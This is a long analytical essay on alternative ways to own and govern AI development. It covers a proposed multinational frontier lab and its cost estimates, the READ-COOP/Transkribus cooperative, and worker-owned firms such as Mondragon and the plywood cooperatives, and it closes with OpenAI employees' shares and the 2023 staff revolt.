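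They set no total budget or chip target either, saying only that the infrastructure would cost tens of billions of dollars. They count on machines that Europe has built or planned: JUPITER in Germany, a French supercomputer called Alice Recoque, and five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Together these would have more than half a million chips, or about a million H100 equivalents if each chip counts as two. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The 2027 date now looks unrealistic, because the EU opened bidding for the gigafactories only on 30 July 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026).

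Abecassis and colleagues are more confident about talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States or China. They think a well-funded project with a public purpose could bring many of them home. But the figure includes people who left long ago for American companies, and citation counts reflect past work more than the ability to run a huge training job today. The partners would also share the cost of expert-labelled data, which is harder to get than text from the internet.

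Researchers would work at a few core sites rather than in every member state. Each state could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and its access to the models could depend on how much it put in. Governments would supervise the project, but appointed managers would run it. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for members, publish them or combine these options. Abecassis and colleagues do not say how many votes each state would have, so members would still have to negotiate that.

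Abecassis and colleagues argue that a joint model is feasible because training is a fixed cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Countries can share the cost of training, then run the model on their own machines. They also point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the leading models while spending less. A partnership could bet on new methods instead of matching every rival's spending. Even if it fell short of the frontier, its members would gain better infrastructure and more skilled staff.

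### What a frontier programme costs

The blueprint's projections start from two systems built by xAI. The leading training run of 2025 cost $480 million in hardware and electricity, excluding staff, and Abecassis and colleagues assume that this cost grows by a factor of 2.4 a year. They assume that the leading cluster's cost starts at $3 billion and grows by a factor of 1.9 a year. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates that development costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. The table shows how much this higher rate changes the cost of a run.

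| Year | Leading run, 2.4 times a year | Leading run, 3.5 times a year | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.48 billion | $0.48 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $5.9 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

At the faster rate, a single training run in 2028 would cost as much as the whole cluster in the last column, so clusters would have to grow faster too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted in 2024 that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. Abecassis and colleagues cite that forecast and warn that their own figures are unreliable.

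A lab also pays for experiments and failed runs. The main training runs for Apertus 1.5 used about 2 million of the project's 9 million chip-hours. At the same ratio, a frontier lab with a $1.1 billion training run would spend about $5 billion on the whole programme.

OpenAI's chip count implies a higher figure. Roughly half of its compute went to inference in 2025, which would leave the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s for research and training at the end of that year. At $1.58 an hour, the cost of a heavily used public chip in the earlier example, these would cost about $12 billion a year. Anthropic's deal with xAI alone is worth up to $15 billion a year, although some of that capacity will serve customers. The blueprint's sums for 2026 may still be enough for one training run, but they are far too low for a year of work at a leading lab.

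A partnership that bought the leading cluster every year from 2026 to 2028 would spend a total of $37 billion, or roughly $12 billion a year. Governments could afford this. The six G7 countries other than the United States have a combined GDP of about $21 trillion, so they would spend about 0.06% of it each year. Germany alone would need to spend about 0.25% of its GDP. Abecassis and colleagues argue that no bridge power could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a wartime economy, but that claim is hard to reconcile with these figures.

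The argument for pooling money is stronger if costs keep rising. Announced spending on OpenAI's Stargate project is more than $100 billion a year. That is about 2% of German GDP, close to what Germany spent on defence in 2024, but only about 0.5% of the six countries' combined GDP.

### CERN and Airbus

Abecassis and colleagues cite both CERN and Airbus as precedents, but the two organisations work very differently. CERN's member states pay a total of about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, shared according to national income, which is only slightly more than the projected cost of the leading training run of 2026. Each state has one vote in the governing council. CERN's founding treaty took effect in 1954, its first accelerator started in 1957, and a second, briefly the most powerful in the world, followed in 1959. Disputes between members over the treaty that the council cannot settle go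 to the International Court of Justice, unless the members agree on another method. The treaty bars military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

Airbus began with an agreement between France and West Germany in 1969, after the British government had pulled out. Its first airliner, the A300, entered service in 1974 but sold poorly for several years, and the consortium did not report a profit until around 1990. Governments lent the partner companies money to develop each aircraft, and the companies repaid it from sales. After a long case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the United States put European support between 1968 and 2006 at $18 billion. Airbus had no treaty procedure like CERN's for disputes among the partners. The French and German companies held equal shares, so neither could overrule the other, and governments often had to help break deadlocks.

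A frontier model is more like an Airbus plane than a CERN experiment, because customers can choose a rival's product and the developer needs their money or feedback to pay for and improve the next one. CERN approved its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994 and first switched it on in 2008. It could take that long because physicists had no better accelerator to use elsewhere.

Airbus had far more time than an AI lab would. It took five years to get from the agreement to a plane in service. If the cost of the leading training run grows 2.4-fold a year, it rises about 80-fold in that time. An airliner can also stay in production for decades, so its maker has time to repay a government loan, but a model may lose its customers within months. A partnership that borrowed as Airbus did would therefore need either a protected market, such as its members' public services, or grants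 in place of loans.

CERN is the better guide for research into new kinds of model or into safety, where several countries can use the same results and nobody has to sell anything. Much of that work could stay public, but a lab that published everything about its best commercial model would struggle to charge for it. Whether to release the most dangerous capabilities is a separate question.

### Slow decisions and a fair share of the work

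Multinational projects often decide slowly because each government wants a say. Abecassis and colleagues accept that their precedents would need major changes to keep pace with AI, and they rely on managers with wide freedom to act. The EU moved quickly on a narrow task when it opened a competition in February 2026 to build a European frontier model and picked the winner in June. But choosing a winner is much easier than getting seven finance ministries to approve another $10 billion after a disappointing training run.

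States also want factories and jobs in return for their money. Before the formal bidding for gigafactories, the EU received 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to The Good Lobby, a civic organisation. The EU plans to support up to seven gigafactories. Spreading work across countries can be expensive even among experienced partners. Airbus delayed its A380 in 2006 partly because German and French engineers had used different versions of the same design software, and the wiring did not fit.

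AI might suffer less from this problem, since a researcher in Warsaw can use chips in Finland. Some training can also run across several sites. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* cites a French agency and the University of Bristol, which are working on methods that let each computing centre contribute to training while keeping its data on site. But Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that a single large site still performs slightly better, and it also keeps the researchers together. With a single site, some countries would have to pay for chips they don't host.

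### American chips and another competitor

The partnership would depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues admit in their notes. Owning the chips gives some protection, because those already in a German data centre would keep working if Washington blocked the next shipment, whereas a foreign company can switch off an online service at once. Airbus also depended on American suppliers, including General Electric, which made the engines for its first airliner. But General Electric did not compete with Airbus, and an American government that sees AI as a contest might be less willing to supply a rival.

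*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership in which allies pool money for the very large clusters that frontier training needs, and estimates that a cluster typically costs around ten times as much as a training run on it. American participation would solve much of the problem of scale and supply, but it would leave the other members exposed to the government whose decisions they fear most.

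That fear became more concrete in June 2026, when the US government told Anthropic to disable access to two of its most advanced models. The order barred foreign nationals, including customers in the EU, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) reports that G7 leaders at a summit that month asked AI companies for a "trusted partnership" that would give their countries access to frontier models. The European Commission has since said it will explore buying access jointly and plans emergency measures in case a supplier cuts Europe off. Joint purchasing is much cheaper than training a model, but a contract offers little protection against an export ban.

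Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that mid-sized countries work with companies such as Google DeepMind or DeepSeek on smaller models that copy the abilities of larger ones. These would suit most public services, but the countries would remain behind the frontier and depend on somebody else to build the large model. Abecassis and colleagues expect that dependence to become a greater disadvantage if AI systems start doing AI research, because the leaders could then improve their models faster than anyone could copy them. A partnership that started late would face the same problem.

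A new lab would also add a competitor to an already crowded race. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership without shareholders could spend more on safety, and that other labs might have to do the same if this spending helped the partnership recruit the best researchers. But they also promise members stronger military capabilities and a better position against rival states, which are reasons to hurry. A state-backed lab might face less pressure than a company, but it would still face some.

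### What governments have committed

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). EFAI will be a nonprofit lab, and its private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

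Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), which AI agents wrote from another outlet's report, gives the computing allocation as 100 million chip-hours a year. That would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously and cost roughly $160 million a year at $1.58 an hour. If the €1 billion is separate from this allocation and lasts five years, the lab will have about $400 million a year, around 3% of the $12 billion estimated above. The lab plans to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, so it is closer to CERN than to Airbus. A breakthrough could matter a great deal, but the budget is too small to compete with the leading labs on their current methods.

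In 2026, the EU held a competition to build a single open model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters. The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). On JUPITER alone, 2.5% would be about 600 chips. The winning consortium, EUROPA, is led by the Italian company Domyn and will build a model for all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

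Larger sums are going to other projects. In September 2026, 19 EU countries launched a project to put more than €10 billion into AI for industry, as Krempl (2026) reports in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*. The gigafactories are due to receive up to €10 billion in public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, says they are closer to a subsidy for private business than a traditional public resource, because the private partners must supply 66% of the capital and pay all the running costs.

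The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) summarises a report to its AI Office, with contributions from more than 100 experts. They said that private investment drives frontier development and that Europe should first remove obstacles such as scarce computing power, energy and capital, rather than treating a publicly owned lab as the obvious next step. Some also wanted the EU to back a few high-risk projects with large potential rewards. When the experts met in April 2026, they thought the next one to two years could be decisive. EFAI expects to start work about a year after that meeting.

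## Running an AI service as a user-owned cooperative

READ-COOP runs Transkribus, an online service for reading old documents that is owned by some of its users. The cooperative took over the service from research projects that had received €10.6 million from the European Union, about 1% of the initial funding reported for the planned EFAI lab. Transkribus needs far less money because it does one job and doesn't need a frontier model.

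### From research project to cooperative

Suppose an archivist uploads photographs of a court register from 1696. The software finds the lines of handwriting and drafts a transcription, which the archivist corrects. The corrected pages can then train a model for that clerk's handwriting. With users' consent, the cooperative also trains general models on such pages for everyone on the platform.

*The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025) traces Transkribus, a service that reads handwriting, to two funded projects. TranScriptorium received €2.4 million between 2013 and 2015 and built the recognition software. Its successor, READ, received €8.2 million between 2016 and 2019, and the University of Innsbruck used it to develop a service for the public. By early 2019 Transkribus had 20,000 registered users and could read handwriting with about 5% of characters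 wrong. That error rate came from pages used to check the model during training, so accuracy on new documents may have been lower. The developers estimated that creating the same training data from scratch would cost €2 million to €3 million.

The grant ended in June 2019, when most of the service was still free. Günter Mühlberger, who led READ, had proposed a cooperative in the 2015 grant application. Other European research projects had turned into foundations, associations or limited companies. Mühlberger argued that nobody could speculate on a cooperative's shares, because members can sell them only at face value. Austrian law also limits members' losses in a bankruptcy to twice the value of their shares.

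Agencies that help researchers start companies were less enthusiastic, since they were used to limited companies in which the university holds a stake. The team chose to form a European Cooperative Society, which needs at least five founders from more than one EU country and €30,000 in capital. Twelve founders signed in July 2019. The first money came from the founders' shares and from large contracts that Mühlberger had arranged during the project, such as one to transcribe court records for the National Archives of Finland. The university provided office space and computers for the first few months.

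### Shares, votes and turnout

A share costs €250. An individual member has one vote and pays a further €62.50 a year. An institution gets one vote for every four shares, up to five votes, and pays €250 a year. It can buy more shares to support the cooperative. Members get discounts, early access to new features and a chat channel with the staff. They also elect the board, according to Transkribus' *Press and Media*, and vote on the statutes at a general meeting. The cooperative reinvests its profits.

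READ-COOP had 227 members in October 2024. Private individuals made up 45% of the members and held 10% of the shares, while universities, libraries and archives held 56% of the shares. If each private member owned one share, the shares were worth roughly €250,000 in total. That is about 2% of the research grants, so the members could not have paid for Transkribus themselves.

The table shows attendance at the annual general meeting, including members who sent someone to vote for them.

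| Year | Members | Present or represented | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 55 | 34 | 62% |
| 2021 | 87 | 49 | 56% |
| 2022 | 113 | 41 | 36% |
| 2023 | 147 | 58 | 39% |
| 2024 | 209 | 61 | 29% |
| 2025 | 255 | 75 | 29% |

Terras and colleagues call this engagement exceptional. They report average attendance of 42% and cite research on British consumer cooperatives in which at least 95% of members took no part in governance. But their average counts the small early meetings as heavily as the later ones. With all six years combined, attendance was 37%. Consumer cooperatives also tend to have far more members, which makes high turnout harder. Still, 29% is a good result for a cooperative whose members live in dozens of countries.

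Most Transkribus users are not members. In October 2024 Transkribus had about one member for every 1,000 of its 235,000 registered accounts, and had processed 90 million images. Transkribus' *Read Old Dutch Handwriting with AI* now gives 500,000 users and 200 million pages, but READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past* still puts membership at just over 250.

Anyone can join, but someone who only wants to read three family letters has little reason to. Users who don't join cannot attend members' meetings, and the members who set the prices get a discount. In practice, "user-owned" means that a small group of committed users owns a service that many others rely on.

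### Where the money comes from

At these rates, 227 members pay about €38,000 a year in fees, which would not cover one experienced software engineer. The cooperative had 36 employees in October 2024, equivalent to about 21 full-time posts. In October 2020 it started charging for pages through credits that users buy. It also sells subscriptions and websites where archives can publish their collections. Large transcription contracts bring in more. Free accounts now include 50 credits a month, which lets people try the service and attracts paying customers.

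Terras and colleagues report that wages took 85% of turnover before the cooperative reduced its staff in early 2024 and 70% afterwards, but they don't give turnover in euros. If a full-time post costs €60,000 on average, turnover is about €1.8 million, of which membership fees supply only 2%. The cooperative therefore depends on its customers much as an ordinary company does. Heavy use brings in money, unlike at the free Public AI Inference Utility.

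### Why the software stays closed

Users can export their images and transcriptions at any time, but not the models, even those trained on their own corrections. Terras and colleagues argue that if READ-COOP published its core software, a large AI company could copy it and take the income that pays the staff. Members have questioned this policy. One pointed out that sharing a model inside Transkribus does nothing for people who work elsewhere.

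Thibault Clérice, a researcher at the French institute Inria, made a stronger objection in a published review of the study. READ-COOP improves its models with users' work and then sells access to them, which Clérice compares to OpenAI's practice. The French company Teklia, by contrast, publishes its tools and model weights. Clérice also found that until 2024 READ-COOP had promised in its terms of service that users could export models they had trained. It then removed the clause, apparently without notifying users. Clérice works on eScriptorium, an open-source alternative to Transkribus, and declared this as a possible competing interest.

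Terras and colleagues reply that READ-COOP has no investors who can take out the profit, and that anyone may become a member and vote on how it uses the technology. This is a good answer for members but less convincing for the many users who supply corrections without joining, because they would have to retrain their models if they moved to another service.

### What members think

Terras and colleagues studied the cooperative largely as insiders, since seven of the nine authors were board members, according to the paper's disclosure. They reviewed minutes, messages and server reports, and discussed them over six months. They also surveyed members in September 2023 and did not answer the survey themselves.

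The survey received 34 replies, from 29% of private members and 21% of institutional ones. More than half of respondents had joined in the first 18 months, and 84% had been to at least one monthly meeting, which only about a quarter of members usually attend. The results therefore describe the most committed members.

These members were happy with the cooperative. Thirty-two of the 34 said that membership made them feel engaged, and 21 thought the cooperative structure made a technology provider more transparent, but only nine thought it made a provider more efficient. A quarter mentioned cost as a drawback. Seven members said they joined for the discount, and only three said they joined to influence the cooperative's direction. Thirty named discounts as a benefit for institutions. So control seems to be a welcome extra for most members rather than the main attraction.

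Terras and colleagues warn that READ-COOP may be an outlier. It had large grants and a university behind it, and it was the first service of its kind that people could use without technical skills. Archives that work together also tend to choose the same software, which makes it harder for rivals to win them over. The study does not compare READ-COOP with a similar service under different ownership, so it cannot show how much the cooperative form contributed to READ-COOP's success. Clérice, one of the two reviewers, made this criticism when rejecting the first version, while the other reviewer approved the revised one. *The cooperative governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Mannan, Pek and Papadimitropoulos, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles to READ-COOP, using archival data and published material, to suggest rules for future cooperatives. It does not measure whether cooperative ownership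 works better.

### Competition from general models

General AI models can now read old handwriting too. *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (2025) cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which large language models outperformed older systems on historical records. *CHURRO* (2025) introduced a specialised open-weight model for historical documents. According to *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026), this model has 3 billion weights and is more accurate than commercial alternatives at a fraction of the cost. A model of that size fits on an ordinary laptop.

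READ-COOP has responded by building a better model and planning to use other developers' models too. Prokop (2026) reports in *Introducing Text Titan II* that the cooperative's latest general model learned from more than 250 million words. In the cooperative's own test, on 2,016 pages chosen to resemble what its users upload, the model made about 47% fewer errors than its predecessor. The improvement is large, but archives cannot tell from this comparison whether an outside general model would do better.

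The cooperative's two executive directors told Park (2026), in *Bringing AI back to the community*, that they would connect outside language models to Transkribus instead of trying to build a large one. Users will have to opt in, and the platform will show them what data the outside company receives and for how long. The plan is sensible because READ-COOP's recognition software is easier to replace than its pooled training data and its relationships with archives. It has already replaced that software several times, and its recent models adapt a published design called TrOCR.

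Casual users are the most likely to leave, since a chatbot can transcribe a few letters. An archive with a million pages also needs to store, correct and publish them in a standard format, and it may not be allowed to send them to a foreign company. Transkribus' *For Researchers* promises that all processing happens on the cooperative's own servers in Austria, although that promise will need an exception for outside models. The main danger is financial. With wages at 70% of turnover, a 30% fall in income would leave nothing for servers or other expenses unless the cooperative cut its staff again. In a crisis it cannot easily sell itself to an investor, so it would have to ask its members for more money.

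### Cooperatives that use AI without owning a model

Terras and colleagues searched for a year and found no other cooperative that develops and hosts its own AI platform for others to use. Many more cooperatives use AI in their work. Scholz and Tortorici's *5 Ways Cooperatives Can Shape the Future of AI* mostly cites large farm cooperatives. IFFCO in India uses AI in applying fertiliser, the Dutch dairy cooperative FrieslandCampina uses it to check quality, and Fonterra in New Zealand uses it to analyse milk production. These firms have money and data from many farms, so they could probably train narrow models of their own, but the examples don't show whether any of them owns the models it uses.

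Technology cooperatives usually belong to their workers. Some, such as Animorph and Fiqus, sell machine learning skills to clients. In its RooLLM project, the Canadian technology cooperative Hypha is experimenting with open models that an organisation can run on its own machines. According to *The Other AI* (Andi, 2026), questions about privacy and the use of ChatGPT and Claude prompted the project. Hypha has also built a prototype that helps founders of cooperatives write their bylaws, which Andi describes as essentially a prompting tool. Hypha owns both applications but did not train the models they use.

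A cooperative that runs an open-weight model depends less on a supplier than one that buys a service. But only a cooperative that trains or adapts a model can also decide what the next version learns. READ-COOP did this when it used its members' data to build a model for Dutch records.

Money is the usual obstacle to going further. In a review of the study of READ-COOP, Trebor Scholz suggested that very large cooperatives, particularly banks with billions in revenue, may have more potential than small start-ups, but added that many of the large ones are cooperatives in name only. Andi thinks America's rural electric cooperatives could be a starting point for community data centres, since one in New Hampshire already sells broadband to its members. The cooperatives would still have to find customers for the computing power.

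### A checklist for user-owned services

READ-COOP's history suggests five conditions for a service of this kind:

- **Someone else pays for the first version.** READ-COOP inherited a working product. A new cooperative can save much of that cost by starting from an open-weight model, but it still needs money to adapt the model and pay staff before customers arrive.
- **The task is narrow and members share it.** A Finnish archive and a Dutch one both want accurate transcriptions, so they rarely disagree about what the software is for.
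- **Members supply data that others lack.** Their corrections should improve the model, and a competitor should not be able to download them.
- **Customers cover the running costs.** Membership fees are too small, so the price has to rise with use, and the cooperative has to charge people who are not members.
- **Enough members will work for free.** In 2024, three of READ-COOP's five board members took no salary.

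Suppose regional newspapers form a cooperative to build a tool for searching and summarising council debates. The cooperative adapts an open-weight model, rents four chips for $22,000 each a year and employs five people at $60,000 each, for a total of $388,000 a year. With 200 newspapers, each pays $1,940 a year, slightly less than the $2,400 a newspaper with 20 journalists would pay for a commercial chatbot at $10 per person per month. With only 40 newspapers, each pays $9,700, and most would choose the chatbot.

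The newspapers meet the condition of a narrow, shared task, but they may not meet the one on data, because council debates are usually public and an AI company can train on the same records. The newspapers' unpublished notes and corrections would give the cooperative a better chance of offering something the chatbot cannot.

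## Giving workers ownership

Users own Transkribus, and the people who write its software work for them. Workers can also own a firm themselves. Worker-owned firms exist in many industries and seem to last at least as long as ordinary ones, but few need nearly as much equipment per worker as an AI lab does.

### Cooperatives, share plans and board seats

Members of a worker cooperative hold both control rights and income rights. They often hire a manager, who has to supervise the people who own the firm.

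An employee share plan usually gives workers income without control. The best-known American version is the employee stock ownership plan. A company pays cash or shares into a trust, which holds the company's stock for its employees until they leave or retire. According to *Worker Cooperatives* (Pencavel, 2018), about 14 million employees had such a plan in 2017. Most workers who gained shares this way had no representative on the board.

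Board seats give workers some control but no share of the company's income. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must reserve half the seats on their supervisory board for workers' representatives, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has an extra vote in a tie.

Suppose a lab wants to launch a model that most of its staff consider unsafe. If the lab were a cooperative, its members could vote out the board. Employees with a share plan could only object or resign, and a popular launch would make their shares more valuable. Workers' representatives on a German-style board could demand evidence and delay the launch, but shareholders could outvote them by voting together.

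### How worker-owned firms perform

Among Uruguayan firms that started between 1997 and 2009, about 40% of worker-managed firms closed during the period, compared with 53% of the others, according to *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (Burdín, 2013). The study used the social security records of 29,125 firms. Only 223 were worker-managed, meaning producer cooperatives with no more than one hired employee for every five members. This contrasts with critics' expectation that worker-owned firms will fail often because members may work less hard or pay themselves money that the firm should invest.

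Part of that gap comes from size, since a Uruguayan cooperative needs at least six members and tiny firms close more often. Cooperatives also pay less payroll tax. Burdín therefore left out firms with fewer than six workers and adjusted for taxes, starting size, wages, industry and year of founding. A worker-managed firm was still 29% less likely to close in any given month than an ordinary firm of the same age. The advantage came from services, where the risk was 46% lower before adjusting for tax and excluding tiny firms. The difference was not significant in manufacturing and transport.

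These results cast doubt on the idea that worker-owned firms are rare because they fail. They don't prove that worker ownership improved survival, because people who start a cooperative may be unusually committed to keeping it open.

Plywood mills in the US Pacific Northwest provide better evidence on productivity. Workers founded the first cooperative mill in 1921, and by the 1950s cooperatives made between a fifth and a quarter of the region's plywood. All members received the same hourly pay. The cooperatives bought logs and sold plywood in the same markets as ordinary mills, so Pencavel could compare similar firms. Using data from 7 cooperative, 19 unionised and 8 non-union mills, he estimated that cooperatives made about 13.5% more plywood than unionised mills from the same labour, logs and machinery. They also needed only one or two supervisors per shift, compared with six or seven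 elsewhere, because members monitored each other.

Greater productivity did not mean higher pay. In a related sample of 8 cooperatives and 27 ordinary mills, cooperative workers put in 18% more hours a year and earned 8% less. The table shows how the two types of mill responded, on average, to a 10% rise in the price of plywood.

| Change after a 10% price rise | Cooperatives | Ordinary mills |
|---|---|---|
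| Output | +2.0% | +8.6% |
| Total hours worked | +1.0% | +11.0% |
| Hourly pay | +9.8% | +1.5% |

The first two figures for cooperatives and the last one for ordinary mills are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Even so, cooperatives clearly adjusted pay, while ordinary mills adjusted jobs and hours. An AI lab that behaved like the cooperatives would keep its staff through a slump, but it might grow too slowly when demand for its models rose quickly.

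### Mondragon and the failure of Fagor

The Mondragon group in the Basque Country of Spain is the best-known federation of worker cooperatives. It had 71,415 workers, €11.3 billion in sales and €619 million in profit in 2025, according to Mondragon's *Annual Report 2025*. Its cooperatives put at least 13% of their profits into shared funds, which partly cover the losses of struggling members. In its early decades, the group solved the problem of raising capital by founding a savings bank, which lent local people's deposits to new cooperatives. Regulators now forbid the bank to favour the cooperatives and limit how much it can lend to the group.

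Many of Mondragon's workers have no vote. In 2018 only a third of the 30,903 employees of its supermarket chain, Eroski, were members, and 14,455 of Mondragon's industrial workers were in subsidiaries that were not cooperatives (Basterretxea, Cornforth and Heras-Saizarbitoria, 2020, *Corporate governance as a key aspect in the failure of worker cooperatives*). Size alone does not explain Eroski's low share of members, because another Spanish supermarket cooperative, Consum, had 23,031 workers in 2025 and 93.8% of them were members (Diari València, *Consum Closes 2025 with 9.7% Revenue Increase and 122 Million Profit*).

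Fagor Electrodomésticos, an appliance maker, was the Mondragon group's first cooperative and employed 10,543 people at its peak in 2006. In 2005 it had borrowed heavily to buy Brandt, a French rival with 4,700 workers. Managers proposed the purchase, and 82% of members voted for it. Spain's property boom then collapsed, and demand for new kitchens collapsed with it. According to NCEO's *Mondragon's Fagor Cooperative Declares Bankruptcy*, sales fell by a third in five years. The group, which had already provided €300 million, refused to give another €170 million, and Fagor went bankrupt in 2013.

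Arando and Arenaza Bengoa (2018), in *Inter-Cooperation Mechanisms in Mondragon*, mainly blame the market for Fagor's collapse. Basterretxea and colleagues agree that the market mattered but argue that Fagor's governance made things worse. The co-workers whom members elected to the board often lacked the expertise to challenge managers. Over several decades, researchers had found that members struggled to understand Fagor's accounts and business plans. Fagor was also slower than its competitors to move production to cheaper countries. One senior Mondragon executive, quoted on Euro2day, said that restructuring Fagor was "like asking a sick man to cut off his own arm".

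The Brandt vote suggests that worker-owners are not always cautious with their own firm's money, although investors approve bad takeovers too. Researchers at an AI lab would understand their products much better than Fagor's members understood a multinational's accounts, but few could judge a $10 billion financing deal.

After the bankruptcy, the group moved many of Fagor's members to other cooperatives and let some of those over 58 retire early. These benefits were for members, and Fagor had never offered membership to the workers of the foreign firms it bought.

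### Why capital is the obstacle

Most workers cannot afford to buy a share in an expensive business. *Participation and Productivity* (Craig and Pencavel, 1995) reports that some plywood cooperatives advertised shares at over $80,000 in the 1980s, and buying one could take most or all of a worker's wealth. A member whose firm failed would lose both job and savings, while an employee of an ordinary mill could invest in something else. Banks usually wanted a mortgage on the mill's property or a limit on members' pay before lending, because lenders fear that members will raise their own wages instead of repaying.

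Members may also vote against investments that pay off after they leave. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 per member and returns $2,500 a year for eight years. Someone who retires in three years gets back only $7,500 and has a good reason to vote no. Members who can sell their shares at full value when they leave avoid this problem, but the next worker has to find the money to buy in.

Worker cooperatives can still own a lot of equipment. *What do we know about worker co-operatives?* reviews the evidence and concludes that they are "not necessarily less capital intensive" than other businesses. But a frontier lab uses far more capital per worker than a normal business. If a newer chip counts as two H100s and costs $40,000 to install, the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 are worth $34 billion. That is $6.8 million per employee for a lab of 5,000 people,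 or $3.4 million for a lab of 10,000. By comparison, an $80,000 share in a plywood cooperative would cost roughly $240,000 in today's money.

A company that rents chips instead of buying them still needs a lot of money. Anthropic may pay xAI $15 billion a year. Divided among 5,000 employees, that is $250,000 each per month, slightly more than the price of the plywood share. Mondragon invested about €5,700 per worker in all of 2025.

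A worker-controlled lab could sell shares without votes, like Alphabet's Class C stock, and keep the votes for its staff. Investors would then depend on people who could vote themselves higher pay. Workers' short horizons should be less of a problem than at a sawmill, because chips and models lose their value within a few years. Equal pay would be harder to keep than in a plywood mill, where workers could learn most jobs quickly. Star AI researchers can earn many times what their colleagues do, and a cooperative that paid everyone the same would probably lose them to rivals.

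### Data labellers and platform workers

People who label data need little more than a computer and an internet connection, so capital is a much smaller obstacle for them. They write example answers, rank a model's replies or mark objects in pictures, often for contractors that serve AI companies.

Suppose an AI company pays a contractor $12 an hour for data labelling and the contractor pays the labeller $6. A cooperative of 500 labellers who each work 1,500 hours a year would take in $9 million. If management, software and quality checks cost $2 million, it could pay its members $9.33 an hour. With only 50 members it would take in $900,000, and if its overheads were $500,000, it could pay them $5.33 an hour. A labellers' cooperative would therefore have to be fairly large before its members earned more than they do now.

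A worker-owned labelling firm would also have few customers, and each could switch to a cheaper contractor or, like Apertus's developers, use a model for part of the work. Owning the firm would not give workers a share in the finished model either. Karya, an Indian nonprofit that pays people to record and label speech, partly addresses this by paying them royalties when it resells their data. Workers could have this right to income without owning the organisation.

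Platform workers, who find jobs through an app, have already formed cooperatives. Tortorici and Scholz (2026) report in *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires* that New York's Drivers Cooperative has proposed a law that would help the city's 80,000 drivers buy electric vehicles and move into other jobs. Such a cooperative can own its app and its data, but its members have no control over the companies that build self-driving cars.

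In *Cooperative AI?*, Scholz and Tortorici admit that the cost of computing, research and talent keeps cooperatives out of large-scale AI. They want cooperatives to share infrastructure through federations and to share ownership with public institutions. They also want governments to give grants to worker-owned technology firms and require public services to use cooperative platforms. That requirement is probably the most practical of their proposals, because a guaranteed public customer would make it easier for a cooperative to borrow.

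Tortorici and Scholz also want cooperatives to adopt openly socialist politics and ally with unions, even if that splits the cooperative movement. Alliances can win funding and laws, but a political split might drive away members and customers. Their examples, such as laid-off workers who occupied a car-parts factory near Florence, show that unions can help a cooperative get started, but all are far smaller than a frontier lab.

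Workers can also influence AI without owning it. In the 1970s, Scandinavian unions worked with researchers to shape the computer systems that employers were introducing. *Participatory AI* builds on that tradition but focuses on adapting existing models to particular workplaces, because no community could realistically afford to take part in training the largest ones.

### Staff shares and the revolt at OpenAI

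Employees of AI labs often own valuable shares in them. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. After its restructuring that month, employees and investors other than Microsoft held about 47% of the company. Its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the board, so the staff have a large financial stake but little formal control.

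In November 2023, OpenAI's employees showed that they could overrule a board. On 17 November, the company's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

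The staff had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, up from $29 billion early that year. At the earlier valuation, a $1 million stake would have been worth only about $340,000. But the employees who revolted weren't simply choosing between safety and money. The board gave almost no explanation, and the interim chief executive said it had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. Many employees may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, fear that OpenAI would collapse or pressure from colleagues.

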